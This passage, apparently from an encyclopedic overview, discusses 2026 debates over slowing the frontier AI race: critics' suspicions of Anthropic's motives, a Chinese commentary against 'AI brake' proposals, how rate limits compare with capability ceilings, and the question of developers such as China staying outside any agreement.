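Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition could make AI more dangerous, but did not want him to decide the remedy. When Anthropic called for a slower race, it was winning and preparing to sell shares to the public. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, went further and called the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". New York legislator Alex Bores noted that technology companies had long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

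Similar suspicions exist in China. Huxiu's commentary *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* ("We Must Not Be Frightened by Silicon Valley's 'AI Brake' Talk", 2026) argues that a company or country that slows down while it is behind will never catch up, and that compulsory standards and audits would entrench America's lead in law. It also calls Pachocki's case contradictory, because he asks everyone to slow down while citing the need to defend against other dangerous AI as a reason to keep building stronger models.

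The objection about catching up is stronger against some limits than others. Amodei's proposal to limit the rate of progress could preserve the leader's advantage, since a company that is six months ahead would stay ahead if everyone moved at the same speed. A common ceiling on capability would reduce that advantage, because the leader would reach the ceiling first and have to wait while the others caught up. A company that proposes a ceiling it is about to reach is therefore giving up some of its lead, unless it can also choose when to raise the ceiling.

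Developers who never agree to a limit remain a problem. No Chinese company is known to have joined the talks, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause in September "because the Chinese won't pause". He may be right that China would continue if America stopped alone, but Amodei's plan includes seeking an agreement with China, and by November the two governments had begun to discuss AI safety.
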